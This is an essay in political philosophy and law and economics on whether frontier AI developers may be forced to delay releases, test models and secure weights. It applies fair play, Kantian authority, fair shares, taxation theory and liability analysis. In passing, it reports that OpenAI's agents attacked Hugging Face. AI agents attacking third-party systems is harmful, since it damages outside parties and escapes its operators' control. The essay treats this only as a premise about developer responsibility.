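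A developer benefits in several ways when its rivals hold back their models. Its staff are less likely to suffer an attack that a stolen model made possible. The company is also less likely to face new restrictions, because an attack that used one developer's model might lead Congress to restrict them all. And if it releases a model while its rivals wait, it takes some of their customers. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, B's restraint is worth $6 billion to A if A releases its model, and waiting as well would cost A only $2 billion.

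A seems to meet even Rawls's stricter condition, since it accepted those customers by selling to them, but winning customers from a rival that holds back doesn't by itself create an obligation. A shop that opens on Sundays gains from a religious competitor that closes, but it needn't close too, because the shops aren't partners in any scheme. The case for fair play has to rest on physical security, the sort of good Klosko had in mind. The lost customers then help explain why it would be unfair to break the safety rules while others keep them.

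The principle of fair play explains why a developer should obey a law that its rivals already obey better than it explains why Congress may pass one. When Anthropic delayed training in November and Google carried on, Google broke no rule of a joint enterprise, because no such enterprise existed. Klosko assumed, as Edmundson does, that forcing people to cooperate is unjust if they have no obligation to. On Klosko's view, that obligation arises only when enough others cooperate. A defender of Klosko can answer that a law makes everyone start together, so each developer owes the others its restraint from the first day, which is the conditional duty again, based on fairness.

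A developer that owes its rivals something might still want to choose what it gives them. The philosophers Jiafeng Zhu and Brookes Brown think that fair play allows this. In one of their examples, John runs on paths that his neighbours clean every Saturday, and he bakes them cakes instead of helping. That seems fine. Similarly, a developer might offer to publish its safety research instead of waiting 60 days.

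In *Fair Play and Discretionary Response*, Klosko (2025) answers with the case of Alicia, who lives in a well-defended country and would rather make documentaries about the army than serve in it. If she may choose, so may everyone else, and the country might lose its defence. She can't reply that enough other people are serving. If the army needs only half of those eligible, a lottery or another fair method should decide who is excused. Klosko also points out that people tend to overrate their own efforts and to judge moral questions in their own favour, so even well-meaning people would often contribute too little.

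This seems right about a developer that offers research in place of a delay, because the developer would be judging an exchange in which it might have billions of dollars at stake. The argument also counts against relying entirely on laws like California's SB 53, under which developers write their own safety frameworks. But it supports a uniform rule only where individual choice would be unfair or threaten the benefit. If two ways of protecting a model's weights work equally well and cost about the same, fair play doesn't justify requiring one of them.

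### How much testing is enough?

Immanuel Kant argued in *The Science of Right* that people would need a public authority even if they were all perfectly well-meaning. Ripstein (2009) reconstructs Kant's reasons in *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, and the most relevant one here concerns judgement.

Ripstein starts from the idea that rights must limit everyone's freedom in the same way. A driver therefore owes a pedestrian the care that a reasonable person would take, not merely his best effort, because otherwise her safety would depend on how able and conscientious he happened to be. But no rule can settle how it applies to every case, and a second rule about how to apply the first would have the same problem, so somebody has to judge. If either the driver or the pedestrian had the final say, that person would decide how far the other's rights or freedom extend. Neither has to accept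 the other's verdict, so they need a body that can decide on behalf of everyone, such as a court applying a public law.

Waldron (1999), in *Kant's positivism*, starts instead from people's disagreement about justice. Citizens can go on disagreeing about whether a parent should be free to disinherit a child, but the community still needs one answer about who gets the property. Ripstein thinks that the problem would remain even if the driver and the pedestrian happened to agree, because their agreement would be a coincidence and neither would have authority over the other.

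Safety testing is a good example. Suppose three developers test whether their models will help with a cyberattack. The first makes 300 dangerous requests, the second 3,000 and the third 30,000, and every model refuses every request. If the tests resemble real use, the first developer can be about 95 per cent confident that its model complies with no more than one request in 100. The second can be equally confident about one in 1,000, and the third about one in 10,000. If criminals make a million such requests to each model a year, the models might still comply up to 10,000, 1,000 and 100 times respectively.

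The developers can't determine from statistics which of these numbers is low enough. That depends on how much harm each failure would do and how much delay is worth accepting to prevent it, and sensible people disagree about both. A rule that requires 30,000 tests settles the matter for all three developers and for the people they put at risk, though it may not be the best number. The second developer had arguably taken reasonable care before the rule, but it falls short if it stops at 3,000 tests afterwards.

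Despite this uncertainty, on any sensible view a company that releases a powerful model without any testing fails to take reasonable care, even if no regulator has said so. Ripstein also thinks some disputes have only one possible answer. The Kantian argument can explain why a developer comes to owe 30,000 tests rather than 3,000, but the developer already owed some testing before a public authority set the number.

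Kant also held that nobody has to leave other people's property alone without assurance that they will do the same for him. On Ripstein's reading, someone who holds back without this assurance lets others use him for their own purposes. A developer might make the same argument about waiting while its rivals release their models, but Ripstein confines the point to property, contracts and other acquired rights. People's rights over their own bodies don't depend on assurance, and the most feared attacks would kill or injure people.

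Rivals also do not violate a developer's rights by taking its customers. Ripstein discusses a collector who buys a rare stamp that other people were saving up for. The collector disappoints them, but they had no right to the stamp. A disadvantage against rivals may still be a good reason to excuse a developer from a heavy cost.

If Ripstein is right, it matters who judges how much risk is acceptable. A developer that writes its own framework under SB 53 largely decides for itself how much risk other people must accept, which is what the Kantian argument rules out. The FRONTIER Act would give that judgement to a private organisation that the developer hires, which gives the organisation a reason to be lenient. A licence from the Commerce Department makes such an organisation more like a public judge, but only if the department is willing to withdraw licences from organisations that are too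 lenient.

### When others do less than their share

A public authority can also decide how much each developer owes towards work that protects everyone, such as general safety research. Murphy (1993), in *The demands of beneficence*, asked what happens to duties to help when other people ignore them. If everyone must do as much good as possible, those who comply have to give more whenever others give less. *Fair Morality* objects to this, and adds that such a principle can demand larger sacrifices from people with unusual abilities even when everyone complies. Under that principle, a developer might owe more than its rivals simply because it had an exceptionally good safety team.

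Murphy proposed a "compliance condition", under which a principle of beneficence should not become more demanding as fewer people comply with it. Each person must do only what they would have to do if everyone did their part. Murphy (2000) defends this as a collective understanding of our responsibility for one another's well-being in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*. Suppose that ten developers ought to spend $1 billion a year between them on defences against AI-assisted attacks, and five refuse. On Murphy's view, each of the other five still owes $100 million a year, rather than the $200 million it would take to cover the shortfall.

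*Fair shares and others responsibilities (2008)* objects that people who need help shouldn't have to suffer for other people's failings either, and that they stand to lose much more than someone who contributes a little extra. *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping Fair Cost Sharing in Duties to Rescue* accepts that the extra demand is unfair but concludes that we must meet it anyway. On this view, shirkers wrong both the people who do their work and those they fail to help. *The limits of nonideal duties* partly defends Murphy by arguing that fair shares can support equally extensive duties and also explain where those duties stop, which his critics tend not to explain.

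The philosopher Zofia Stemplowska, who has written about countries that take in refugees when others won't, thinks that under some conditions people have an enforceable duty to do more than their share when others don't do theirs. She contrasts this with the view that they may have a humanitarian obligation to do more, but that nobody may force them. The victims' objection seems strong enough to defeat Murphy's view when many lives are at stake and the extra cost is modest. But a legislature, unlike a private donor, can usually make the shirkers pay. If Congress can reach the five developers that refused, it should collect their $500 million from them before it asks the other five for more.

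Murphy's principle excuses less delay than a developer might hope. In the prisoner's dilemma, waiting three months costs A $2 billion if B waits too, and $3 billion if B releases. If A's fair share is a sacrifice of $2 billion, and the cost rises evenly with time, A must still wait two months when B releases. A law that also bound B could require the full three months without increasing A's sacrifice. If A objects that its fair share involves no sacrifice, because it would be better off if both waited than if neither did, it can hardly complain about a law that makes both wait. Murphy's limit applies only when waiting is a way of helping others, not when A has to wait because its own model is dangerous.

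### What gives a regulator authority, and what takes it away

These arguments explain why somebody should set a standard, but not why a particular legislature or agency should. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, thought an authority is legitimate if people would act better on the reasons they already have by obeying it than by deciding for themselves. A regulator can compare incident reports from every company, may hear from intelligence agencies about who is trying to steal model weights, and loses no sales when a release is late. A developer's engineers usually know more about how their own model works. On Raz's view, a regulator might therefore have authority over how well developers must protect their weights, but not over the details of training.

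The political philosopher David Estlund warned against inferring that people are entitled to rule because they know best. He thought democratic laws have authority because they come from a procedure that is acceptable to all reasonable points of view and tends to make better decisions than chance would. His warning applies to developers as well as officials. Anthropic may know more than any senator about what its models can do, but that doesn't entitle it to decide how much risk the senator's constituents should run.

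Klosko defends democracy as fair, whether or not it makes better decisions. He thinks that when people need a common policy but disagree about it, each should have an equal say. He compares Denmark, which largely locked down when COVID-19 arrived, with Sweden, which stayed mostly open. By his figures, Sweden had lost about 218 people per 100,000 by January 2023, and Denmark about 137. Experts could advise on which measures would save lives, but he thinks elected officials had to decide whether open schools and greater freedom were worth more deaths. How many tests a model needs is a similar question.

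Klosko thinks citizens should normally presume that such decisions bind them, but may drop that presumption if a decision is egregiously unfair or incompetent. A regulator's ignorance can make a safety rule incompetent. If a regulator demands 30,000 tests for a danger that the model doesn't pose, obeying doesn't help the developer act on the reasons it already has, so by Raz's argument the rule has no authority. The developer may still have some duty to comply while it asks the regulator or a court to correct the mistake, since a company that ignored every rule it thought mistaken would again be judging its own case.

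Excluding the people a decision affects can make it unfair. Klosko imagines that Clara's neighbours trim the trees on their street and then demand, without consulting her, that she paint the firehouse red. Even if her work is no harder than theirs, they have followed their own preferences and ignored hers. Startups could make a similar complaint about rules that large developers negotiated with officials. So could people abroad, since an American model may endanger them and they cannot vote in American elections. But their exclusion does not excuse American developers from obeying the law, because most people abroad would presumably want more protection from dangerous models.

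### Do frontier rules favour the largest firms?

Regulatory capture occurs when regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves. It undermines both Raz's and Klosko's defences of authority, because captured rules serve the wrong reasons and give some people far more than an equal say. The R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* argues that lawmakers who lack expertise turn to the companies they mean to regulate, so incumbents often end up writing the rules. Eric Miller, who wrote the Washington Examiner op-ed attacking Amodei, thinks that the next breakthroughs are more likely to come from small developers, and that Americans will be worse off if Amodei's proposals protect Anthropic from them.

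Some evidence supports the critics. Anthropic has drafted its own bill, and a compliance department costs a large company a much smaller share of its revenue than it costs a small one. Outside assessment could also cause delays. If the Commerce Department licenses only a few verification organisations, a developer that needs one for the first time may wait months while established rivals keep theirs on retainer. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, examine this market every year, and the assessment requirement would apply only to the very largest developers.

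Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimates that only five to ten American firms build frontier systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Rules confined to those firms would leave most small developers alone. The industry was also concentrated before Congress had passed any frontier law. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, describe Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as already dominant, and worry that these companies will use their position against startups that build on their models. They propose forbidding unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality of service. Repealing safety rules would not prevent dominant providers from disadvantaging those startups.

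Capture can also make rules too weak. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) studied how large AI companies influence governments and found that people most often justify capture by arguing that regulation stifles innovation, that rules are red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. All three are normally arguments for less regulation. This suggests that voters should worry at least as much about laws that require too little of the largest firms as about laws that keep out those firms' competitors, though some developers may want the latter.

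A particular frontier rule might be a disguised attack on small companies, but the evidence so far doesn't show that frontier rules in general are. One check is whether a small developer with a safe model could comply at a reasonable cost. A rule requiring tests for dangerous abilities might pass, especially if several organisations can carry them out, but one requiring a large compliance department whatever the model can do would fail.

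Developers must still take reasonable care when large firms have shaped a rule to serve their own interests. If those firms have weakened a testing standard, meeting it doesn't show that a developer took reasonable care, especially if its own lobbyists weakened it. If they have added needless requirements to keep competitors out, a smaller company has good reason to challenge those requirements, but it still has to make its model safe.

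## How far compelled safety costs resemble taxes

People who defend compulsory safety costs often compare them with taxes. A citizen must pay whatever tax the legislature sets, even though, if Nagel was right, she had no duty to give that amount without being taxed. If she has no complaint, perhaps a developer that must spend three months securing its model has none either. But some philosophers think the citizen does have a complaint. A safety rule also differs from a tax in several ways, most obviously in that it controls what a company does instead of taking its money.

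### Nozick on taxing wages

Nozick claimed that taxing earnings from labour is "on a par with forced labor". Suppose a nurse works 40 hours a week and pays a quarter of her wages in tax. Nozick thought that taking her earnings from ten hours' work was like making her work ten hours for somebody else's purposes. Essential Scholars' *Essential Nozick* (2023) explains that he meant the two are morally equivalent, which is a weaker claim than that they are the same thing.

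Nozick defended the claim by comparing two men, in a passage that Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2024) reproduces. One works extra hours to buy goods beyond his basic needs, while the other prefers leisure. Most of us would object if the state made the second man spend his free time working for the needy. Nozick asked why the state may then take the goods that the first man gave up his free time to buy.

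Stark (2005), in *Enslaving the Beachcomber*, considers a tax on what people could earn, whether or not they earn it. A beachcomber with a talent for law might have to become a lawyer to pay it. John Rawls objected to such a tax because it would force able people into well-paid occupations. Stark argues that anyone who accepts this objection must also accept Nozick's objection, unless they think time on the beach is worth more than time at work. He doesn't recommend a way out, but suggests that every tax interferes with somebody's idea of a good life, so protecting one activity only shifts the burden to another. Similarly, if Congress spares developers the cost of containing their models, hospitals have to spend more on protecting themselves or live with more risk.

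The obvious reply to Nozick is that nobody forces the nurse to work 40 hours. Verdict's *Freedom, Taxes, and Forced Labor* (2014) argues that his comparison, if it has any content, reduces to the older slogan that taxes are theft. That seems right, because the tax takes something from her only if the money was already hers. Faulkner (2018), in *Is Taxation on a Par with Forced Labour?*, goes further, arguing that Nozick's argument presupposes something that would make redistributive taxes acceptable. The comparison still has defenders, including Moore (2021), in *Taxation, Forced Labor, and Theft*, and Jason Brennan, who applies it to "at least some taxation". Nozick himself may have stopped defending it. According to Richard Salsman, he amended his view and later endorsed inheritance taxes.

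### Who owns income before tax?

In *The Myth of Ownership* (2002), Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel argued that nobody has a prior right to pre-tax income. They reasoned that markets cannot exist without government, which in turn depends on taxes. Money, banks, companies and patents all depend on laws that taxes pay for. The nurse's payslip may show $5,000 before tax, but she could never have received that sum if nobody paid for the courts that enforce her contract.

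According to *The Myth of Pretax Income*, a review of Murphy and Nagel's book, the two thought that people tend to ask what could justify moving away from the pre-tax distribution, and wrongly assume that this distribution was fair to begin with. They wanted to judge the whole system of property and tax by how it works and what it produces.

A frontier developer depends on the law at least as much as a nurse does. Its investors can normally lose no more than they put in, and courts protect its trade secrets and enforce the contracts under which it sells access to its models. If Murphy and Nagel are right, it has no more claim to the profit it would have made without safety laws than the nurse has to her pre-tax pay.

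One could read them as saying that citizens owe the state a contribution in return for this legal framework. Wendt (2023), in *Taxation and the Moral Authority of Conventions*, thinks a different reading is stronger. On this reading, conventions, including tax laws, help determine what belongs to whom, so a tax doesn't take anything the taxpayer was morally entitled to. Wendt points out that we need conventions anyway, because without them there is no fact about exactly how deep a landowner's rights to oil go, or how much pollution from a factory is tolerable. How much risk a developer may impose by running a model on its own servers seems to be a similar question.

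Libertarians criticised Murphy and Nagel's argument. Reason's *Property Wrongs* (2003) accused them of arguing against a "libertarian bogeyman". According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Dan Moller holds that property is a moral phenomenon that constrains laws and conventions, and that people can have claims to control things before any legal system recognises those claims. *On The Right to Private Property and Entitlement to One's Income* accepts Murphy and Nagel's conclusion but argues that they reached it by the wrong route. It argues that even if people have a right to the fruits of their labour, nobody can say what those fruits are without rules about fair bargaining and pricing, so it doesn't matter whether property is a natural right.

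*Morals and Markets* raises a more serious worry that their concept of property could leave the state unrestrained by its citizens' moral rights. If law alone decided what people own, a tax of 100 per cent on one unpopular company would take nothing from it. Wendt avoids this result because he thinks that private property exists to let markets produce wealth and to let people run their own lives, and that these purposes limit what a legislature may do. On his view, an ordinary tax doesn't infringe anyone's entitlements, but an excessive one does. This seems the best position in the debate. It implies that a developer has no right to profits untouched by safety law, but may object to rules so heavy or so changeable that owning a business would have little point.

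Wendt also thinks that bad property rules still determine who owns what, provided they do more good than harm. A rich person whom the state taxes too lightly therefore owns the money she keeps, which makes it easier to believe Nagel's claim that she need not give it away. This helps developers less, because even if a company owns the revenue from an insecure model that the law should have stopped it from selling, that doesn't show it was entitled to put people at risk.

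### What defenders of a minimal state allow

Nozick accepted limits on what people may do with their property. According to Cohen (1986), in *Self-Ownership, World Ownership, and Equality*, Nozick thought the state may, if necessary, force people not to harm others, but should never force them to help. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* traces the state's power to the moral prohibitions that anyone may enforce. So people who live near a risky factory may have the state stop the manufacturer on their behalf.

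Protection costs money, though, and Nozick's readers disagree about whether his minimal state could tax people to pay for it. Feser (2000), in *Taxation, Forced Labor, and Theft* (an earlier article with the same title as Moore's), says that Nozick allowed whatever taxes the minimal state needed. According to an article from the Mises Institute, his state had no power to tax, and he expected most people to buy its services. Feser suspects that Nozick's arguments, applied consistently, might condemn even taxes for protection. His suspicion is understandable, since a person who must work ten hours to pay a tax does the same work whether the tax funds the police or something else.

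The libertarian philosopher Eric Mack offers a reason to allow taxes for defence. An army protects everyone in the country, including those who refuse to pay for it, so too many people may refuse. Normally the state would need their consent to take their money. Mack compares them to an unconscious patient who needs surgery to survive. The surgeon may operate, because the patient's right not to be cut open without her consent applies only when she can consent. Mack suggests that getting everyone's consent to pay for defence is similarly impossible.

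The Mises Institute article replies that the surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient because the patient would probably want to live, whereas taxpayers are conscious and some have refused. It also suggests that people could sign contracts to pay for defence on condition that enough others signed. Mack himself sees a different difficulty, which is that tax assessors could not be sure of leaving everyone better off without knowing how much protection is worth to each person.

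The reply about the patient is good, but it is hard to imagine 330 million people negotiating a conditional contract to fund an army. Frontier developers are few enough to negotiate one about safety, but competition law may forbid it.

In *Taxation with Representation*, the legal scholar Richard Epstein justifies a minimal system of taxes by its benefits rather than by consent. He argues that taxpayers receive more from such a system than they pay. Suppose the nurse pays $4,000 a year for police, courts and armed forces, and their protection is worth $10,000 to her. She ends up $6,000 better off, unlike a forced labourer. Epstein thinks Nozick's comparison goes wrong because it leaves out this benefit.

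If Mack or Epstein is right, the state may make a nurse who has never hurt anyone pay for protection against people who might. It would then be strange if the state could not make a company pay to contain a danger the company creates. Epstein's test, which asks whether people gain more than they lose, is for those who pay for protection against others. The state doesn't have to show that a developer passes this test, even though the developer may lose more from a delay than it gains from everyone's safety, just as it doesn't have to show that a burglar benefits from the law against burglary.

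The case for protective taxes does matter for costs beyond a developer's own precautions. By Epstein's reasoning, Congress could charge developers a levy to pay for government testers if the resulting protection, for instance from rivals' models, was worth more to the developers than the levy. The same reasoning doesn't support a levy to retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI. Nozick held that reducing a seller's income by competing with him does him no wrong of the relevant kind, and he would presumably have classed the retraining as help. A reader who isn't a libertarian may think retraining is a good use of public money, but then has to defend the levy as an ordinary redistributive tax.

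Whether a cost is a precaution or a contribution also affects what the state owes in return. Wendt notes that a hiker may break into a cabin to survive a storm but must compensate the owner, because the break-in still infringes the owner's rights. Similarly, if Congress took over a developer's chips for a month to test other companies' models, it should pay the developer for their use. It owes a developer nothing for requiring it to keep its own agents under control.

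### Comparing the two feature by feature

The table compares an income tax with a typical frontier safety rule. The last column says how each difference affects the case for compulsion.

| Feature | Income tax | Safety rule | Compelling the safety cost is |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state takes | Money | Mostly control over conduct | Harder to justify |
| Who has to comply | Most earners | A few firms | Harder, unless those firms create the risk |
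| Size of the burden | Fixed in advance by a rate | Often open-ended | Harder |
| Payer's part in the problem | Often none | Builds or runs the dangerous model | Easier |
| Who finally pays | Mostly workers | Owners, users and workers | Neither, in most cases |
| Revenue | Yes | None, apart from fines | Easier for Nozick, harder if we count the total cost |
| Achieving the purpose | Reliably raises money | Uncertain | Harder |

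How far a compelled safety cost resembles a tax depends most on the payer's part in the problem. A tax for poor relief takes money from people who may not have made anyone poor, but OpenAI was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Nozick drew a similar distinction in a footnote to *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He asked whether his principle of compensation imposed a preferred distribution of wealth, and decided that it didn't, because people owe the compensation as a result of their own particular acts. OpenAI likewise has a duty to contain its agents because it runs them.

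A developer can't be held to the same duty for dangers it has no part in. Nozick imagined a medical researcher who makes an effective drug from common chemicals and refuses to sell it except on his own terms. The researcher deprives no one, since others can get the same chemicals. By the same reasoning, a developer that builds a model to find weaknesses in software and keeps it safely in-house doesn't owe hospitals access to it. A law that made its engineers scan hospital systems for free would be closer to forced labour than any tax is.

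Safety rules are in one respect harder to justify than taxes, because they also control what a developer does. A developer that pays $300 million in tax can still decide what to build and when to sell it. If the government instead requires a three-month delay that costs $300 million, the developer loses the same amount and some of its choice over when to sell. Nozick's second argument against taxation is that people who decide what work you must do, and for what purpose, become part-owners of you. This argument applies better to a direct order than to a tax.

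Murphy and Nagel's reply is less useful here, because it is about who owns money. Stark quotes them as saying that a tax on earning power "would effectively force work on those who could otherwise survive without wage earnings". So one can deny that people own their pre-tax income and still object when the state directs their actions.

The strength of that objection depends on the rule. A ban on releasing a model with poor security forbids one act and leaves all others open, as a speed limit does. The European AI Act's requirement to run adversarial tests makes a developer do a particular kind of work, and a rule that also specified the method and the staff would leave it very little choice. But a company can avoid all these duties by not building frontier models, and investors can put their money into many other businesses, whereas the nurse has to work to eat.

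When a legislature raises income tax, most voters have to pay, and they can vote the legislators out. If it burdens only five or ten companies, most voters pay nothing directly, so they have less reason to ask whether the burden is excessive. Wendt adds that a tax is worse if it discriminates against a minority. But safety rules for nuclear plants also fall on very few companies, and nobody thinks unrelated businesses should share the cost. Singling out a few firms is fair if they are chosen according to the danger they pose. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations does this only roughly, since it includes a harmless model just above the threshold and misses a dangerous one just below. The June order against Anthropic is harder to defend if, as Anthropic argued, the same standard would have stopped its competitors' models too.

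A company can usually work out in advance what it will owe in tax. At the federal rate of 21 per cent, a company with a taxable profit of $1 billion owes $210 million, and one with no profit owes nothing. By contrast, the two kinds of order in the FRONTIER Act could together stop a model for 135 days. If the model earns $10 million a day, the developer would lose $1.35 billion in sales, and another $900 million with each 90-day renewal, even if it was already losing money. Wendt considers stability a central virtue of property rules because people need reliable control over what they own. But a developer has one advantage over a taxpayer, since it can often end the order by fixing the model.

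A company can often pass the cost of a safety rule on to others. Suppose a security rule costs a developer with 50 million subscribers $300 million a year. It could recover the whole sum by charging each subscriber an extra 50 cents a month. If it can recover only half, its owners or staff bear the rest. Raising prices is easier when the rule covers every rival, because none can avoid the cost and undercut the others. Company taxes are passed on in much the same way, so this rarely changes the argument. It may even seem fair for subscribers to pay, since they enjoy a product whose risks fall partly on other people. A long delay is less fair to someone waiting for a medicine that the model might have helped to discover, and that person's loss appears in no one's accounts.

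Taxes also produce revenue, whereas delays mostly use up time. If the state collects $900 million from a developer, the public has nearly that much to spend, and the state can refund the money if the tax was a mistake. If an order costs a developer $900 million in sales, the public receives nothing except any added safety, and the state can't return the lost time. A legislature that weighs costs and benefits should therefore require greater benefits from a delay than from a tax of the same size. For Nozick, however, the lack of revenue would count in the delay's favour. He objected to making people work for purposes that aren't theirs, and a state that makes a developer wait doesn't use the developer's work. The state also has no financial reason to prolong the wait.

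A government can be confident that a tax will raise money, but not that a delay will make a model safer. Amodei's hopes for extra time depended on developers using it well, and a developer that spent a compulsory 90 days on marketing would lose sales without making its model safer. This uncertainty makes compulsion harder to justify, because even the libertarian defences of taxation assume that people get the protection they pay for.

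But the contrast is a little unfair, since raising money is rarely the ultimate purpose of a tax. If Congress taxed developers to pay for safety research, it could collect the money and the research might still fail. Requiring proof that a precaution works would also rule out many sensible ones. A test that costs $100 million and has a one-in-four chance of preventing $1 billion in damage is worth requiring, if those figures are right. A legislature that requires such a test should find out afterwards whether it worked, and repeal the requirement if it didn't.

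The force of the objections about control and uncertainty depends on whether the developer's own model creates the danger, so it would be a mistake to decide the matter by counting the rows of the table. If the model does create the danger, the objections are mainly reasons to choose a less intrusive rule, such as a security standard that the developer may meet in its own way. If the developer has no part in the danger, they may be reasons to reject the rule altogether, and Congress would do better to pay for the protection out of general taxes.

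### Can a company claim a person's liberty?

Nozick's comparison with forced labour is convincing, if at all, because the nurse has only so many hours to live, and that reason doesn't apply to a company. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick based rights on the separateness of persons. Each of us may make a sacrifice now for a greater benefit later, because the same person experiences both. Society can't make the same trade between its members, because it isn't a being with a life of its own, and "there are only individual people". By that standard, OpenAI isn't such a being either. If it closed, that would be a serious matter for its staff and investors as individual people, but not for the company itself.

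Murphy and Nagel's argument gives another reason to treat companies differently. They list corporations among the things that couldn't exist without a legal system. The law lets a company's investors keep their houses when the company can't pay its debts, which is a considerable benefit to anyone in a dangerous business. It seems reasonable for a state that provides this protection to ask for some precautions in return.

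A libertarian can answer that a company is just a way for people to work together, so someone who may train a model with her own money on her own computers shouldn't lose that right by going into business with a thousand others. The argument from legal favours may also justify too much. Most newspapers are companies, and few people think that a state may censor a newspaper because its owners have limited liability. Any conditions the state attaches to a legal favour should at least be related to it. Unlike censorship, requiring precautions against harm that a company may be unable to pay for is related to limited liability.

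Both sides can agree to ask what a particular rule does to each of the people behind the company. Shareholders lose money when a release is late, but Nozick's argument was about earnings from labour, and dividends aren't earnings from labour. The engineers lose some freedom because they can't finish the model they wanted to, but nobody forces them to work for anyone, and they can turn to securing the model or take another job. A founder who has given ten years to the company may feel more like the nurse, but having to wait three months to sell a product is very different from having to work three months for somebody else.

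Some proposals would restrict individuals much more directly. Anyone the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act threatens with prison can object in their own name, whether or not companies can. Rules about what a chatbot may tell adults also limit what those adults can read, and a developer can fairly object on their behalf, as a newspaper can for its readers. It can't make that objection to a rule requiring it to protect its model weights. Nozick's premise that each person has only one life also applies to people outside the company, which makes it hard to defend risking their lives for investors' returns.

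## Taxing risk, suing for harm, or ordering precautions

A government can use a tax to change how people carry out an activity, as well as to raise money. A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, equals the harm an activity does to others, so that the people who profit from it take that harm into account. They may otherwise ignore the harm because it is an externality, meaning that it falls on people outside the transaction. For example, if thieves use a stolen model to shut down a hospital, the patients suffer although they never dealt with the developer.

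A state could instead let victims sue the developer after harm occurs, or order the developer to protect its model beforehand. Each method makes the developer bear a safety cost, but they can produce very different amounts of safety.

### How much care a developer would take

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) defined the efficient level of care as the one that minimises x + p(x)L, where x is the cost of precautions, p(x) is the probability of an accident given those precautions, and L is the loss if an accident happens. Society should keep spending on precautions until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss.

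Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a model that could do $5 trillion of harm. It can choose among four levels of precaution, with these invented costs and probabilities:

| Precautions | Cost per year | Chance of disaster per year | Expected harm per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1 in 1,000 | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Basic | $0.2 billion | 1 in 2,500 | $2 billion | $2.2 billion |
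| Strong | $1 billion | 1 in 10,000 | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Extreme | $2 billion | 1 in 20,000 | $0.25 billion | $2.25 billion |

Strong precautions are best for society, but the developer will choose based on what it has to pay. In the next table, A is the value of the developer's assets, T is a flat tax, F is a fine and q is the chance that the regulator catches a violation. Each row assumes that the state uses only the method in that row.

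| Method | What the developer minimises | What it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | x + p(x)A, if A is less than L | Basic |
| Tax on the measured risk | x + p(x)L | Strong |
| Flat tax on each model | x + T | None |
| Order to take strong precautions | x, plus qF if it disobeys | Strong, if qF is over $1 billion |

Under strict liability, the developer pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was, but it can't pay more than it has. Moving from basic to strong precautions would cost it $800 million a year and reduce expected harm by $1.5 billion, but would save the developer itself only $150 million of that. It therefore stops at basic precautions, and a disaster is four times as likely as it should be. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, because it can't pay the damages a court could order. The threat of a lawsuit therefore doesn't fully deter it.

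Poorer companies take even less care. With these numbers, a developer worth less than about $333 billion would take no precautions, and one would have to be worth almost $2.7 trillion to choose strong ones. Shavell found that when assets are limited, a negligence rule, under which a careful company owes nothing, works better than strict liability. If the courts required strong precautions, a developer worth $2.5 trillion would take them to avoid liability, but our $500 billion developer still wouldn't. Using that valuation also overstates how well liability works, because a company whose model had just done $5 trillion of harm would probably be worth much less.

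A tax on the measured risk avoids this problem. The developer could never pay $5 trillion after a disaster, but it can pay $500 million a year for a one-in-10,000 chance of causing one. Shavell (2010) noted this advantage in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, but also showed that if the tax authority can't observe precautions, the developer pays the same tax however careful it is, so it takes no care. The tax can still discourage it from building dangerous models at all.

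A flat tax also charges companies the wrong amount when their risks differ. Suppose one developer's precautions leave an expected harm of $0.5 billion a year and another's leave $5 billion. A tax at the average, $2.75 billion, charges the careful developer far too much and the careless one far too little. Shavell thought taxes suit air pollution, since a given amount of a pollutant does about the same harm whoever emits it and victims struggle to trace its source. He thought liability suits oil spills, because tankers vary greatly in how dangerous they are. A frontier model seems to fit neither tool well, since its danger depends heavily on the developer's precautions, which a flat tax ignores, and its victims may not know whom to sue.

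The difficulty of measuring harm is an old objection to Pigouvian taxes. Baumol and Oates, in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, observed that taxes equal to the damage had rarely proved feasible. But a regulator needs much of the same information to order precautions. Mistakenly ordering extreme precautions instead of strong ones would cost society $750 million a year.

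### Can insurance fill the gap?

Our developer wouldn't voluntarily insure itself against the full $5 trillion, because nine-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that its victims would otherwise bear. Shavell found that companies in this position never buy insurance if they are indifferent to risk, and that cautious ones don't either if their assets are small enough.

The state could make insurance compulsory. If the insurer can check the developer's precautions, it will charge less for better ones. A fair premium would equal the expected harm, so the developer would choose strong precautions, just as it would under a tax on the measured risk. If the insurer can't check, full insurance could weaken the developer's incentive to take precautions, because the premium would be the same whatever it did.

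The insurer also has to be able to pay, or the judgment-proof problem moves from the developer to the insurer. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for nuclear accidents at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that this cap does not limit the actual harm.

### When rules do better than lawsuits

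Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: whether companies or the state know more about the risk, whether companies could pay for the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

There are strong reasons to regulate the most dangerous models: developers might be unable to pay for the harm they cause, and they might escape being sued. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) observed in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, if a criminal uses a model to steal a woman's bank password, she may never learn that AI was involved. Nobody could sue after a disaster bad enough to close the courts.

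Lawsuits usually cost less to administer than regulation, because courts act only when someone suffers harm, whereas inspectors have to visit careful companies too. But with only five to ten American frontier developers, the difference is small.

The best argument for liability is that developers know their models better than officials do, and a developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to use what it knows. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, added that liability doesn't require society to agree in advance about how dangerous AI is. A legislature has to settle on a view of the risk before it orders an expensive precaution, but a court can measure the harm after it happens.

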